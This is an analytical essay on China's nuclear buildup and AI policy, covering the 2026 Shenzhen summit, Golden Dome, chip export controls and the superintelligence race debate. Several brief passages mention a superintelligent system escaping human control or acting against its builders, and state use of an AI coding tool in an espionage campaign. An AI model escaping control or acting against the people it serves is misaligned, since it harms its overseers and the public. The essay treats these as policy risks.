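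Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has consistently rejected three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. A state worried about survival would make this argument because equal percentage cuts would leave it with very few missiles, but so would a state that intended to catch up, until it had done so. The objection is reasonable in either case, given the difference in size. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives China about 600 warheads, compared with the more than 5,000 believed to be in each of the American and Russian stockpiles, a broader count than the military stockpiles SIPRI reports.

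Trump and Xi met in May 2026, and in September Xi made a state visit to Washington. Neither meeting led to another round of the arms control talks that had stopped after 2023. Chinese and American officials did meet quietly that year, on the sidelines of other gatherings, to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. If China was in fact testing new low-yield designs, the tests would be much better evidence for theater deterrence than anything outsiders know about the silos.

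### The Shenzhen summit

On November 19, 2026, Xi received Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen for the first meeting of the three leaders. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the official text, reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. It also promised a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Lotz (2026) reported for Axios, in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, that the declaration contained no specific reductions and no timetable for negotiations.

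Experts had disagreed about how much to expect. Zhao wrote in September that there was little prospect of arms control agreements in the foreseeable future. Zhang (2026), in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, thought the summit could be a critical moment for starting three-way arms control. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, said afterward that the reaffirmation was positive but action had to follow.

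China did make one small change. Xi repeated the old Chinese position that nuclear weapons should eventually disappear, but according to the Arms Control Association he left out the usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate. Beijing drafts such statements carefully, so the omission may be significant, though it occurred in only one speech. China also agreed to take part in the dialogue.

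The status model predicted something like this. In 2023 Logan and Saunders advised American officials to emphasize the status China would gain by negotiating with the nuclear superpowers as a near peer. At Shenzhen, Xi was the host and one of only three participants, and in his published remarks he called China, Russia and the United States the main victors of the Second World War. China was offered equal rank and agreed to a conversation it had avoided with the United States alone.

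Zhao's account of regime insecurity also predicts this result, but for a different reason. He thinks Beijing wants a settled political relationship before it will discuss nuclear risks, and Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that relations had been "generally stable and improved" during his presidency. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that Xi said after the meeting that the three leaders had agreed major powers should take every country's legitimate security concerns seriously. In Chinese usage, those concerns could easily include Taiwan. A third possibility is that China agreed because the declaration committed it to nothing. The dialogue will be more informative if it ever reaches a subject on which China would have to give something up.

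On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, China replied that it would stop if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons. He called this "a hard thing". China has not confirmed the offer, and Trump may have been simplifying a long conversation.

If China really would freeze its arsenal on those terms, the offer counts against the idea that it is determined to reach parity, because the United States would still have about 1,700 warheads in its military stockpile, nearly three times China's 620. The offer also counts against Kakihara's model, in which a stronger China is unlikely to accept such a gap.

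The offer is weaker evidence that China fears a disarming strike than it first appears. The United States has about 1,900 undeployed warheads in its stockpile, so it could take almost the whole cut from storage and still have around 1,700 deployed. It would need only 640 to aim two at every new silo. A Chinese planner worried about the arsenal surviving a strike should have asked for limits on deployed warheads, missile defenses or surveillance. A round-number cut that narrows the gap between the arsenals is more obviously useful to a government that cares about equal treatment. It would also be useful to one that expected Washington to refuse and wanted it to share the blame for the arms race.

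### Has Washington offered to limit missile defense?

The talks would be a better test if the United States had offered China something that a frightened state would badly want. The United States made a significant concession once, when it accepted limits on missile defense in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and China benefited from those limits without signing the treaty or giving anything up.

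Outsiders do not know whether Washington ever offered Beijing a similar limit in private, but experts proposed one. A Defense One article (2016) suggested that the United States keep its defenses good enough to stop North Korea's simple missiles but too weak to threaten China's more advanced ones. In return, China could agree not to expand its arsenal. By Zhang's dating, and probably by Zhao's, Xi was deciding on the new force at about that time. If Washington had made the offer then, China's answer would have been much more revealing than its later refusals.

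Washington instead gave an assurance that its defenses were aimed at North Korea. This required no concession, and the president's 2025 order later superseded it. Under the theory of costly signals, such an assurance gave China little reason to change course, whether it was acting from fear or ambition. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that missile defense causes more Chinese suspicion of American intentions than anything else, and that past talks on it were too generic and superficial to deal with the disagreement.

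Even a serious offer to limit interceptors would have been an imperfect test of China's aims. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Managing the Impact of Missile Defense on U.S.-China Strategic Stability* explains that China also objects to missile defense for political reasons. Beijing believes Washington uses joint defense projects to strengthen its alliances in Asia and influence its allies' foreign policies. A limit that left those projects in place might not have satisfied China even if China had no expansive aims.

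China's refusals to negotiate are therefore weaker evidence of its motives than its critics often think. Logan and Saunders expected China to resist negotiations if it thought an agreement would make its forces less likely to survive, as in the second-strike model, or would fix it in an inferior position, as in the status model. Since both models predict resistance, a refusal by itself barely changes the odds between them.

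### What the response to Golden Dome could reveal

Golden Dome is a more promising test because it is a large change in an American capability that China says it fears, and analysts can record predictions before most of China's response occurs. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns that the system could cause an arms race without providing the promised protection.

The type of weapon China builds in response will be more informative than the number. A state that wanted only to retaliate would look for ways around interceptors in orbit, such as rockets that burn out faster, the ability to launch many missiles at once, gliders, or weapons that disable the satellites. It would have no particular need for more DF-26s with nuclear warheads, low-yield weapons or a program to track American submarines, none of which would help a Chinese missile reach the United States. If those grew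 fastest after Golden Dome, analysts should give more weight to the nuclear shield, theater deterrence or superiority as motives. Zhao warned in 2022 that the rivalry would become harder to contain if China felt it needed forces for managing escalation, beyond a basic ability to retaliate.

China could also respond to the United States out of a desire for status rather than fear. Logan and Saunders expect American forces to set the standard for a great nuclear power, and they think China is likely to match or surpass American technological advances to display its own status. If China seeks status, it would therefore react to Golden Dome too, probably by building a similar system. The weapon that a Chinese satellite reportedly fired in October 2026 could be an early sign of such copying or a countermeasure to Golden Dome.

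Analysts will also have to separate China's response to Golden Dome from what it was already going to do. The Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 before Trump ordered Golden Dome, so a total near that number would not be evidence of a response. New missiles take years to design, so the first weapons China builds because of Golden Dome may not appear until the 2030s. Weapons that appear in the next year or two are more likely to come from earlier decisions, even if Beijing presents them as an answer to the American program.

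If the United States builds Golden Dome and China's arsenal grows well past 1,000 warheads, Zhang, who ties the size of the buildup to American weapons, could reasonably say he predicted it. So could someone who thinks China wants parity. The table gives made-up likelihoods for this outcome and for two others in which the United States cancels the program. Each case starts from even odds between the two explanations.

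| Outcome | Likelihood under reaction | Likelihood under ambition | Resulting probability of reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US builds Golden Dome and China expands further | 0.9 | 0.85 | 51% |
| The US cancels it and China keeps expanding | 0.5 | 0.85 | 37% |
| The US cancels it and China slows down | 0.5 | 0.15 | 77% |

The first outcome would get the most attention, but analysts would learn the least from it because both explanations already predict it. The cancellation cases are more informative, though the second is harder to interpret because, if Zhao is right about the party's fear of losing power, China might keep building even after a cancellation. If it did, analysts should lose more confidence in the claim that China is reacting to missile defense than in the claim that it is afraid.

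Cancellation is quite possible, since Trump's party lost control of Congress in the November 2026 elections. But cutting off the program's funding would be a poorer test than giving it up in a binding agreement, because a later Congress could fund it again and Chinese planners would have to allow for that.

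## Is China's AI drive a reaction to the United States?

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of its most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Beijing had already spent years planning for AI and a domestic chip industry, so the controls can't have started those efforts, and analysts can compare what Beijing wanted before the controls with what it did afterward. The earlier plans may still have been a reaction to the United States, because Beijing could have feared depending on American technology before Washington withheld any of it.

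OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the controls, which complicates the comparison. Companies and governments around the world then began spending far more on AI. A Chinese program that grew quickly in 2023 could have been a response to the controls, to ChatGPT or to both.

### Chinese plans and American controls

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, described much of the Chinese side of this history to a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026). Most of the recent American dates come from *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, and from notices by three other law firms, Baker McKenzie, Greenberg Traurig, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the export controls.

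| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Sets a goal of leading every major part of the chip industry by 2030 | |
| 2015 | Issues two industrial plans, Made in China 2025 and Internet Plus | |
| July 2017 | Issues the New Generation AI Development Plan | |
| 2019–2020 | | Cuts the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, and keeps the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines out of China |
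| October 2022 | | Restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools |
| 2023 | | Tightens the controls and requires licenses for Chinese companies' units abroad |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
| May 2025 | | Drops the AI Diffusion Rule and warns that using Huawei's AI chips may violate US law |
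| August 2025 | Issues the AI Plus plan for adoption across the economy | |
| January 2026 | | Agrees to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case |
| March 2026 | Releases its 15th Five-Year Plan | |
| May 2026 | | Confirms that Chinese companies' foreign units still need licenses |
| November 2026 | | Restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centers |

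Beijing's ambition in chips is much older than US export controls. China's two largest foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, date from the 1990s and 2000. Made in China 2025 aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 percent of core components and basic materials by 2025. Self-sufficiency would appeal to a government that feared being cut off, but that fear alone would not require it to lead every major part of the industry, the goal Beijing set in 2014. That goal is evidence of independent ambition, though many governments have similar commercial ambitions.

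American progress probably made Beijing's interest in AI more urgent without creating it. In the 2017 plan, China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Outsiders often trace the plan to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's top player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. The first match could have prompted the plan, and so could the reports on AI that the Obama White House published in October 2016. The second match probably came too late, only two months before the plan. The State Council had already included AI in Internet Plus in July 2015, eight months before the first match.

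A government may copy a rival's technology because it fears the rival, because it wants to overtake it, or because the technology looks useful. The 2017 plan is therefore weak evidence for any one of these motives.

Washington was also reacting to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to China's 2017 plan. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans" and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The October 2022 controls followed. By then each government could point to something the other had done first, as the spiral model would predict.

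### What the controls changed

The controls mainly led Chinese companies to find ways around them. The companies smuggled chips and rented computing power in data centers abroad, where they could use Nvidia processors without importing them. The November 2026 rule is meant to stop the renting. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will give Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200s. Data centers that already provide that much have 90 days to get a license. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Xi received Trump and Putin in Shenzhen. Smuggling and renting are weak evidence of Beijing's motives, because any AI company that wanted to keep up would have tried them.

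The controls sped up China's effort to make its own chips. Chan thinks the measures against Huawei and the later controls on AI chips pushed Chinese policymakers to seek self-sufficiency across the whole supply chain. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41 percent. Some of this shift would have happened without a government decision, since buyers who could not get Nvidia's best chips had to buy something else.

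China's work on chipmaking machines is better evidence of a reaction. As long as Chinese companies expected to be able to buy the most advanced type, which only one company in the world makes, they had little commercial reason to develop their own. A laboratory in Shenzhen has now built a prototype, though Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

When the United States loosened its controls in January 2026, it provided a small test of whether China would relax in response. Two months later, Beijing's new five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls, particularly on semiconductors. A government determined to lead the chip industry would have pressed on whatever Washington did, but so would a frightened one, because Washington could take the concession back. Washington tightened the rules again in November.

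State funding also began before the controls, but the controls seem to have changed where some of it goes. Beijing now supports Chinese companies that make equipment for etching chips and printing circuits on them, probably in response to American restrictions on foreign equipment. The controls do much less to explain a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, whose main targets include robots and other AI that acts in the physical world. Beijing has its own reasons to favor robots, because China already has large industries making batteries, sensors and electric vehicles. The division of state money between chips and robots is therefore better evidence of Beijing's motives than the total.

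China's open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run, are harder to attribute to US actions. Chan describes them as a way to win users, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. US chip export controls may have encouraged this strategy indirectly, since a company short of chips benefits when customers run its models on their own chips. The controls also gave Chinese developers a strong reason to build models that need less computing power, and one common design does this by activating only part of the model for each piece of text.

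Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, see a more hostile purpose in the open models. In their view, China uses American models to train its own, then releases its models for free in a way that damages leading US companies' business. DeepSeek's R1 did cause such damage for a time, costing Nvidia about $589 billion in market value in one day. But this doesn't prove that China intended the damage, because companies also give models away for ordinary commercial reasons. The American company Meta did so with Llama, which was the standard open model before Alibaba's Qwen overtook it.

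There is little sign that the controls changed what China wants from military AI. Chan says China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both attack and defense. In its 2019 defense white paper, Beijing already expected AI to change how wars are fought. The US Defense Department had published an AI strategy in 2018. China may have been responding to American military plans, or both armed forces may have seen the same uses for the technology. The controls may still limit what the Chinese military can build, which is one of their purposes.

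Chinese espionage provides a more recent example. Dodge and Hochberg cite a report by the American company Anthropic that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a spying campaign. The group attacked about 30 targets and succeeded against roughly four. The campaign is evidence that parts of the Chinese state will use advanced AI aggressively, but it reveals little about why China is building AI of its own, since the spies used an American model. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, an Anthropic model, largely wrote the section of their paper that describes the campaign.)

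The controls left China's plans for adopting AI across the economy largely unchanged. AI Plus is meant to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, research, education and government services, much as Internet Plus, launched seven years before the controls, was meant to spread the internet across industries. According to Transformer, its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. China would have these problems even without the controls. The controls may have made adoption more attractive, though. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Transformer that the strategy suits a country with strong industry and plentiful data but fewer advanced chips and less money to spend on them.

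### Is China racing for superintelligence?

A country can do all this without trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would be far more capable. Some American officials and executives believe that the first country to build either could gain lasting dominance, and that China is racing to be first.

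Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge University, wrote in the book chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a US-China AI race was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an earlier essay he wrote with Kristy Loke for The Wire China in 2025, argued that most of Beijing's influential advisers did not expect AGI soon and that China's leaders had not made it a national goal. The essay found no sign of a major state investment comparable to the Manhattan Project.

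American companies have found warnings about Chinese AI useful. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead. But such warnings can be true even when companies have selfish reasons to make them, so the companies' incentives don't show what China is doing.

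Chinese policy documents are more direct evidence. AI Plus does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and the new five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. These documents suggest that Beijing wants AI mainly as a tool for growth, although a government that wanted to race in secret would not announce it in a five-year plan. Much of Transformer's article is based on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent of his work.

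In their October paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) build on this argument. They agree that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also cite Washington's willingness to sell H200 chips to China as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

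They worry most that Washington could start the race it fears. If Beijing came to believe that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world, it might feel forced to compete. The United States might then lose the race or provoke a war. The AI could also escape human control, because both sides would have less time and less reason to make it safe.

Other specialists think China takes AGI more seriously. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, agrees that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society but denies that China has "de-emphasized" AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, have said they want to build AGI. The Chinese government may not share their goal, but it has let them pursue it openly.

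Some Chinese scientists also expect to reach AGI by a different route. Most leading American companies rely on training ever larger language models with more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute for general AI, doubts this will be enough and argues that true AGI has to interact with the physical world. If Zhu is right, some of China's spending on robots is also spending on AGI, and outsiders who look only for giant data centers will miss it.

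Beijing's views may also have changed since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Chinese leaders who saw AI mainly as an economic tool would have had good reason to reconsider. American officials have also begun to describe the technology differently. In its announcement of the November rule, BIS (2026) called the restricted processors "super intelligence" chips, which makes it easier for Beijing to conclude that Washington is racing.

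### The compute gap

China has much less computing power for AI than the United States. Chan told the House committee in April 2026 that China's best models trail the American ones by several months or more. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. That averages more than $160 billion each, about nine times Alibaba's annual average.

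Chinese chipmakers are expanding quickly. Huawei expects to produce 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000. Each chip is much less capable than Nvidia's best, so Huawei connects hundreds of them into larger systems, which use more power than comparable American ones. China's foundries want to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years, but they have to use older machines that waste more chips and raise the cost of each one.

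This gap doesn't show that China is unwilling to compete. The controls exist to create such a gap, and even a China desperate to reach superintelligence would lag if it could not get enough chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives two recent examples, based on unnamed sources, of possible delays that need not reflect any change in a company's goals. Moonshot AI, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026 but may now have to wait until 2027.

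A country might also choose to stay slightly behind. It can want the technology as much as the leader does and still prefer that someone else pay for the first version. Distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one, lets Chinese companies benefit from research American companies paid for. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that the growing use of this technique could make the chip controls less effective. The strategy has become less reliable because OpenAI and Anthropic have improved their safeguards against distillation. Those safeguards are one reason for Z.AI's delay.

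How Beijing uses its compute is better evidence of its intentions than how much it has. A government racing for superintelligence with too few chips would have a strong reason to pool them in one or two laboratories. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize compute, and China's chips remain spread among competing companies. Beijing's new venture capital fund is more than twice the size of Alibaba's three-year AI budget, so the government could probably have paid for a large national project.

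This is reasonably good evidence that China was not in an all-out race by early 2026, but weaker evidence about the future. Beijing might be putting chip production first so that it can build larger models later, and that strategy would look much the same from outside as one aimed only at economic growth.

### The case from Chinese revisionism

Dodge and Hochberg's argument, which closely follows the deterrence model, begins with China's political goals. They argue that China and the United States want fundamentally different world orders and that AI is a means of gaining the power to shape one. In their view, Beijing's military and technological investments serve revisionist aims, including a possible invasion of Taiwan. They want the United States to deny advanced AI to China as broadly as possible and develop its own as fast as it can.

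Dodge and Hochberg apply the same reasoning to China's proposals for governing AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for international cooperation on AI and proposed a new world organization to promote it. Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing wants rules because it intends to break them while the United States obeys, and because a country that is behind gains when everyone else slows down. They cite China's record on trade agreements and, as precedents, German and Soviet violations of arms treaties.

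The point about being behind is sound, but it doesn't depend on revisionist aims, because a China that feared American dominance would also want to slow the United States down. The Wire China essay treats the same kind of proposal as a sign of real interest in cooperation. That is too generous if it rests only on statements, since Beijing can call for cooperation without giving up much. An offer to let foreigners inspect its largest data centers would be better evidence, because a government planning to cheat would find that offer much harder to make.

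A deeper problem is that Dodge and Hochberg assume China's motive before they look at its AI policy. On their reading, China is trying to trap the United States if it proposes rules and is determined to win if it rejects them. Their strongest evidence of revisionism is therefore about Taiwan and trade, and someone who doubts that evidence will find little in their account of AI to persuade them.

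Dodge and Hochberg's paper is also less opposed to Ó hÉigeartaigh's than it first appears, because its argument doesn't depend on China racing for superintelligence. They call AI a general-purpose capability and describe a contest over chips, talent and energy, which fits a China that wants to use AI in its factories and armed forces. Such a China could become much more powerful, and more dangerous to Taiwan, without trying to build superintelligence.

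The two sides disagree more sharply about what the November 2026 rule will do. Dodge and Hochberg expect denial to preserve the American lead, while Rendall and colleagues fear that a more competitive American policy will provoke China. If Beijing begins to concentrate its chips in a secret national project in 2027, Rendall and colleagues could say that Washington provoked it into racing, and Dodge and Hochberg could say that it had always wanted to race. Evidence that the planning began before November 2026 would favor Dodge and Hochberg, but the planning could still have been a reaction to earlier American chip controls, which had been in place for four years by then.

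## What can the nuclear case teach about Chinese AI, and what can it not?

An analyst who wants to use the silos to forecast China's conduct in AI needs an argument that connects the two. In its simplest form it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Fear of the United States drove China's nuclear buildup.
2. The same leaders and pressures govern China's AI effort.
3. Fear of the United States therefore probably drives the AI effort too.

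Someone who thinks ambition, not fear, drove the nuclear buildup can use the same analogy to reach the opposite conclusion about Chinese AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) is certain of China's "revisionist intentions" and faults the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan for mentioning China only twice and ignoring the political goals Beijing pursues through technology.

### How far one disputed case can move a forecast

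The premise about nuclear motives is uncertain, and the uncertainty carries over to the conclusion. Let *n* be the probability that fear is the main driver of the nuclear buildup. Let *a* be the probability that fear drives the AI effort if it also drove the buildup, and *b* the probability that fear drives the AI effort if ambition drove the buildup. The forecast for AI is then:

*na* + (1 − *n*)*b*

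The table uses made-up values for a weak link between the two policies (*a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.4) and a strong one (*a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1).

| Probability that fear drove the nuclear buildup | AI forecast, weak link | AI forecast, strong link |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 51% | 54% |
| 75% | 55% | 70% |
| 100% | 60% | 90% |

In the earlier worked example, the analyst's estimate about the silos moves only from 50 to 55 percent, which should barely change the AI forecast even if nuclear and AI policy are strongly linked. If the link is weak, even complete certainty about the silos would move the forecast by only ten points. Learning how closely the two policies are connected may therefore be more useful than arguing further about the silos.

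The nuclear case is most closely connected to military AI. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) quotes Xi's report to the 2022 party congress. In a single passage, Xi called on the armed forces he commands to build a powerful strategic deterrent and to speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces".

The nuclear case is a poor guide to why China wants chatbots and robots. Generals and missile engineers shaped the nuclear arsenal, while economic planners, ministries and competing companies shape most of the AI industry. Matt Sheehan found that even China's AI regulations came out of bargaining among people inside and outside the party-state (cited in Kot, 2025, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*). Beijing also wants AI for economic and demographic reasons that have no counterpart in nuclear policy.

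### What scholars use the nuclear analogy for

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common, but they are rarely used to infer a rival's motives. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz included only works that make recommendations about governing AI or reducing its risks, so the review does not test whether a state's nuclear motives predict its AI motives.

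Hatz argues that many uses of the nuclear analogy do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be alike, in response to critics who often object that the two are too different to compare. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for strategic competition, warnings about policies that failed, and precedents for bold proposals. It is also useful to find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI because of some difference between them.

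One warning from the nuclear case is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy while it alone had the bomb. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it expected the plan to lock in American dominance. The superpowers agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only after each had become vulnerable to the other. China might likewise reject AI rules written while the United States is ahead, even if China did not want to overtake it.

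Hatz also reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early attempts to control the bomb, warn against generalizing from one historical case with a possibly biased record. China's buildup is a single case too, and its most important records are still secret.

### Four lessons that may carry over

China probably has several motives for its nuclear arsenal, and a single motive is even less likely to explain its AI effort, which involves many more people and purposes. An analyst can account for this by asking, for each program, who proposed it, when it began, and whether it grew after an American action. The answers may differ even within one industrial policy, as they seem to for chipmaking machines and robots.

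Measures that Washington calls defensive can also look like a bid for dominance. American officials long described missile defense as protection against North Korea, and they have described the chip controls in similar terms. Kot quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who said in 2022 that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling". Kot also quotes an outside analyst who thought the controls would openly block China from becoming an advanced economic peer. Scholars have not agreed on what offense and defense mean in trade, where a chip control may both keep a weapon out of Chinese hands and hold back a Chinese hospital.

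Some Americans have made the harsher interpretation easier to believe. Rendall and colleagues cite the Trump administration's stated aim of "global AI dominance". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. To apply the nuclear lesson here, an analyst would need evidence that Chinese leaders take such statements as a guide to American policy. Internal assessments would be good evidence, unlike public complaints, which an ambitious government would also make.

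Restraint that has lasted for decades can end quickly. China kept a small arsenal for half a century, and by Zhang's dating only about five years passed between the decision to expand it and the discovery of the silos. Beijing's apparent lack of interest in a national race for superintelligence is a similar restraint, but it is much younger, and a shortage of chips may explain some of it. The government could pool chips that companies already own faster than it could dig silos. Orders reserving chips for the state, or leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, would be early signs that this restraint was ending.

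The Chinese experts who meet foreigners may not know what their leaders have decided, as the surprise over the silos suggested. Yet much of the case that Beijing is not racing relies on its advisers' views about AGI. Unlike the nuclear specialists, researchers at Chinese AI companies build the leading models and know what the models can do, but they may still know little about Xi's plans. Before relying on such experts, an analyst should find out whether they helped make earlier decisions or at least predicted them correctly.

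### Where AI differs

AI is a general-purpose technology, and companies develop most of it for profit. Hatz finds that this is why scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of the whole competition. Kot cites Paul Scharre's judgment that military spending on AI is far below the level of an arms race. China would invest heavily in AI even if it had no rivals, so rapid growth in its AI industry is weaker evidence of fear or hostility than rapid growth in its nuclear arsenal.

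This difference supports a calmer view of China's motives, but it makes other governments more suspicious. Kot traces how this happened in Washington. From the 1990s, the United States approved many sales of dual-use technology to civilian customers in China and refused those that would significantly help its military. As the Chinese state, companies and armed forces became more closely connected, American officials lost confidence that they could tell civilian customers from military ones and moved toward restrictions on the whole country. In Jervis's terms, offensive and defensive purposes became harder to distinguish. Kot acknowledges that one case study can't show how widely this explanation applies.

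AI also has no clear point at which a state has enough. A nuclear planner can estimate how many warheads must survive an attack, but a state's safety in AI may depend on what its rival builds next, so fear alone could keep it building indefinitely. If China kept adding warheads long after its ability to retaliate was secure, that would be some evidence of ambition, but continued growth in AI would not be.

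AI may have a rough substitute for "enough" if its benefits spread gradually. Kot cites Jeffrey Ding, who argues that adopting a general technology throughout the economy adds more to a country's power than inventing it first. A state that believed this could feel safe a few months behind the leader.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes another substitute, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this scheme, each power could sabotage a rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI, for example with a cyberattack on its data centers. A state would then need only the ability to sabotage, a more limited goal than winning. But the victim might mistake the sabotage for the start of a war, so the paper recommends that states make clear in advance what they would attack and why.

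AI capabilities are harder to see than missile silos. Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts can't count AI the way they count missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead. This uncertainty encourages each to assume the worst, and it makes finding no evidence of a secret Chinese project less reassuring than finding no silos would be. Satellites can find very large data centers, but they can't show what a company is training inside.

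Specialists disagree about how to respond to this uncertainty. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that a long, ambiguous period before AGI would be more dangerous than its arrival, so faster and more open development might help. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors are already cutting corners on safety.

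Finally, an AI accident could harm the state that built the system. Unlike a missile, which stays in its silo until someone launches it, a superintelligent system might act against its builder. Even a greedy state therefore has reason to be cautious, since leaders who wanted to dominate Asia would still want to survive, and so Chinese interest in AI safety is weak evidence of peaceful aims. But the danger restrains only leaders who believe in it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

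### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a national project, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before China does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind this proposal are also reasons to reject it. The proposal's supporters assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

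If both assumptions are true, China would have good reason to attack the American project before it succeeded, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons. The United States could avoid this only if China failed to grasp the danger, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. In that last case, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would also be terrible. Even if the builders kept control, the few people in charge could use the system to overthrow democracy at home.

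Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as Rousseau's stag hunt. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, instead calls military AI a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, no matter what the other does.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint has an expected payoff of 10*p* and racing has one of 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent, so it would require very little trust in the rival.

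The result depends heavily on two of those numbers. If holding back alone leaves a state at its rival's mercy, and that outcome is worth −100 instead of 0, holding back makes sense only if the state is about 93 percent sure its rival will too. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States likewise builds superintelligence if it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't.

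The other number is the value of winning alone. If a greedy state values that outcome at 12, it prefers winning to mutual restraint, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. People who disagree about Chinese motives are partly disagreeing about this number. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want security, so their case for cooperation is strongest if China is acting from fear. Their case still has some force if China is greedy, because China would also suffer from a war or a loss of control.

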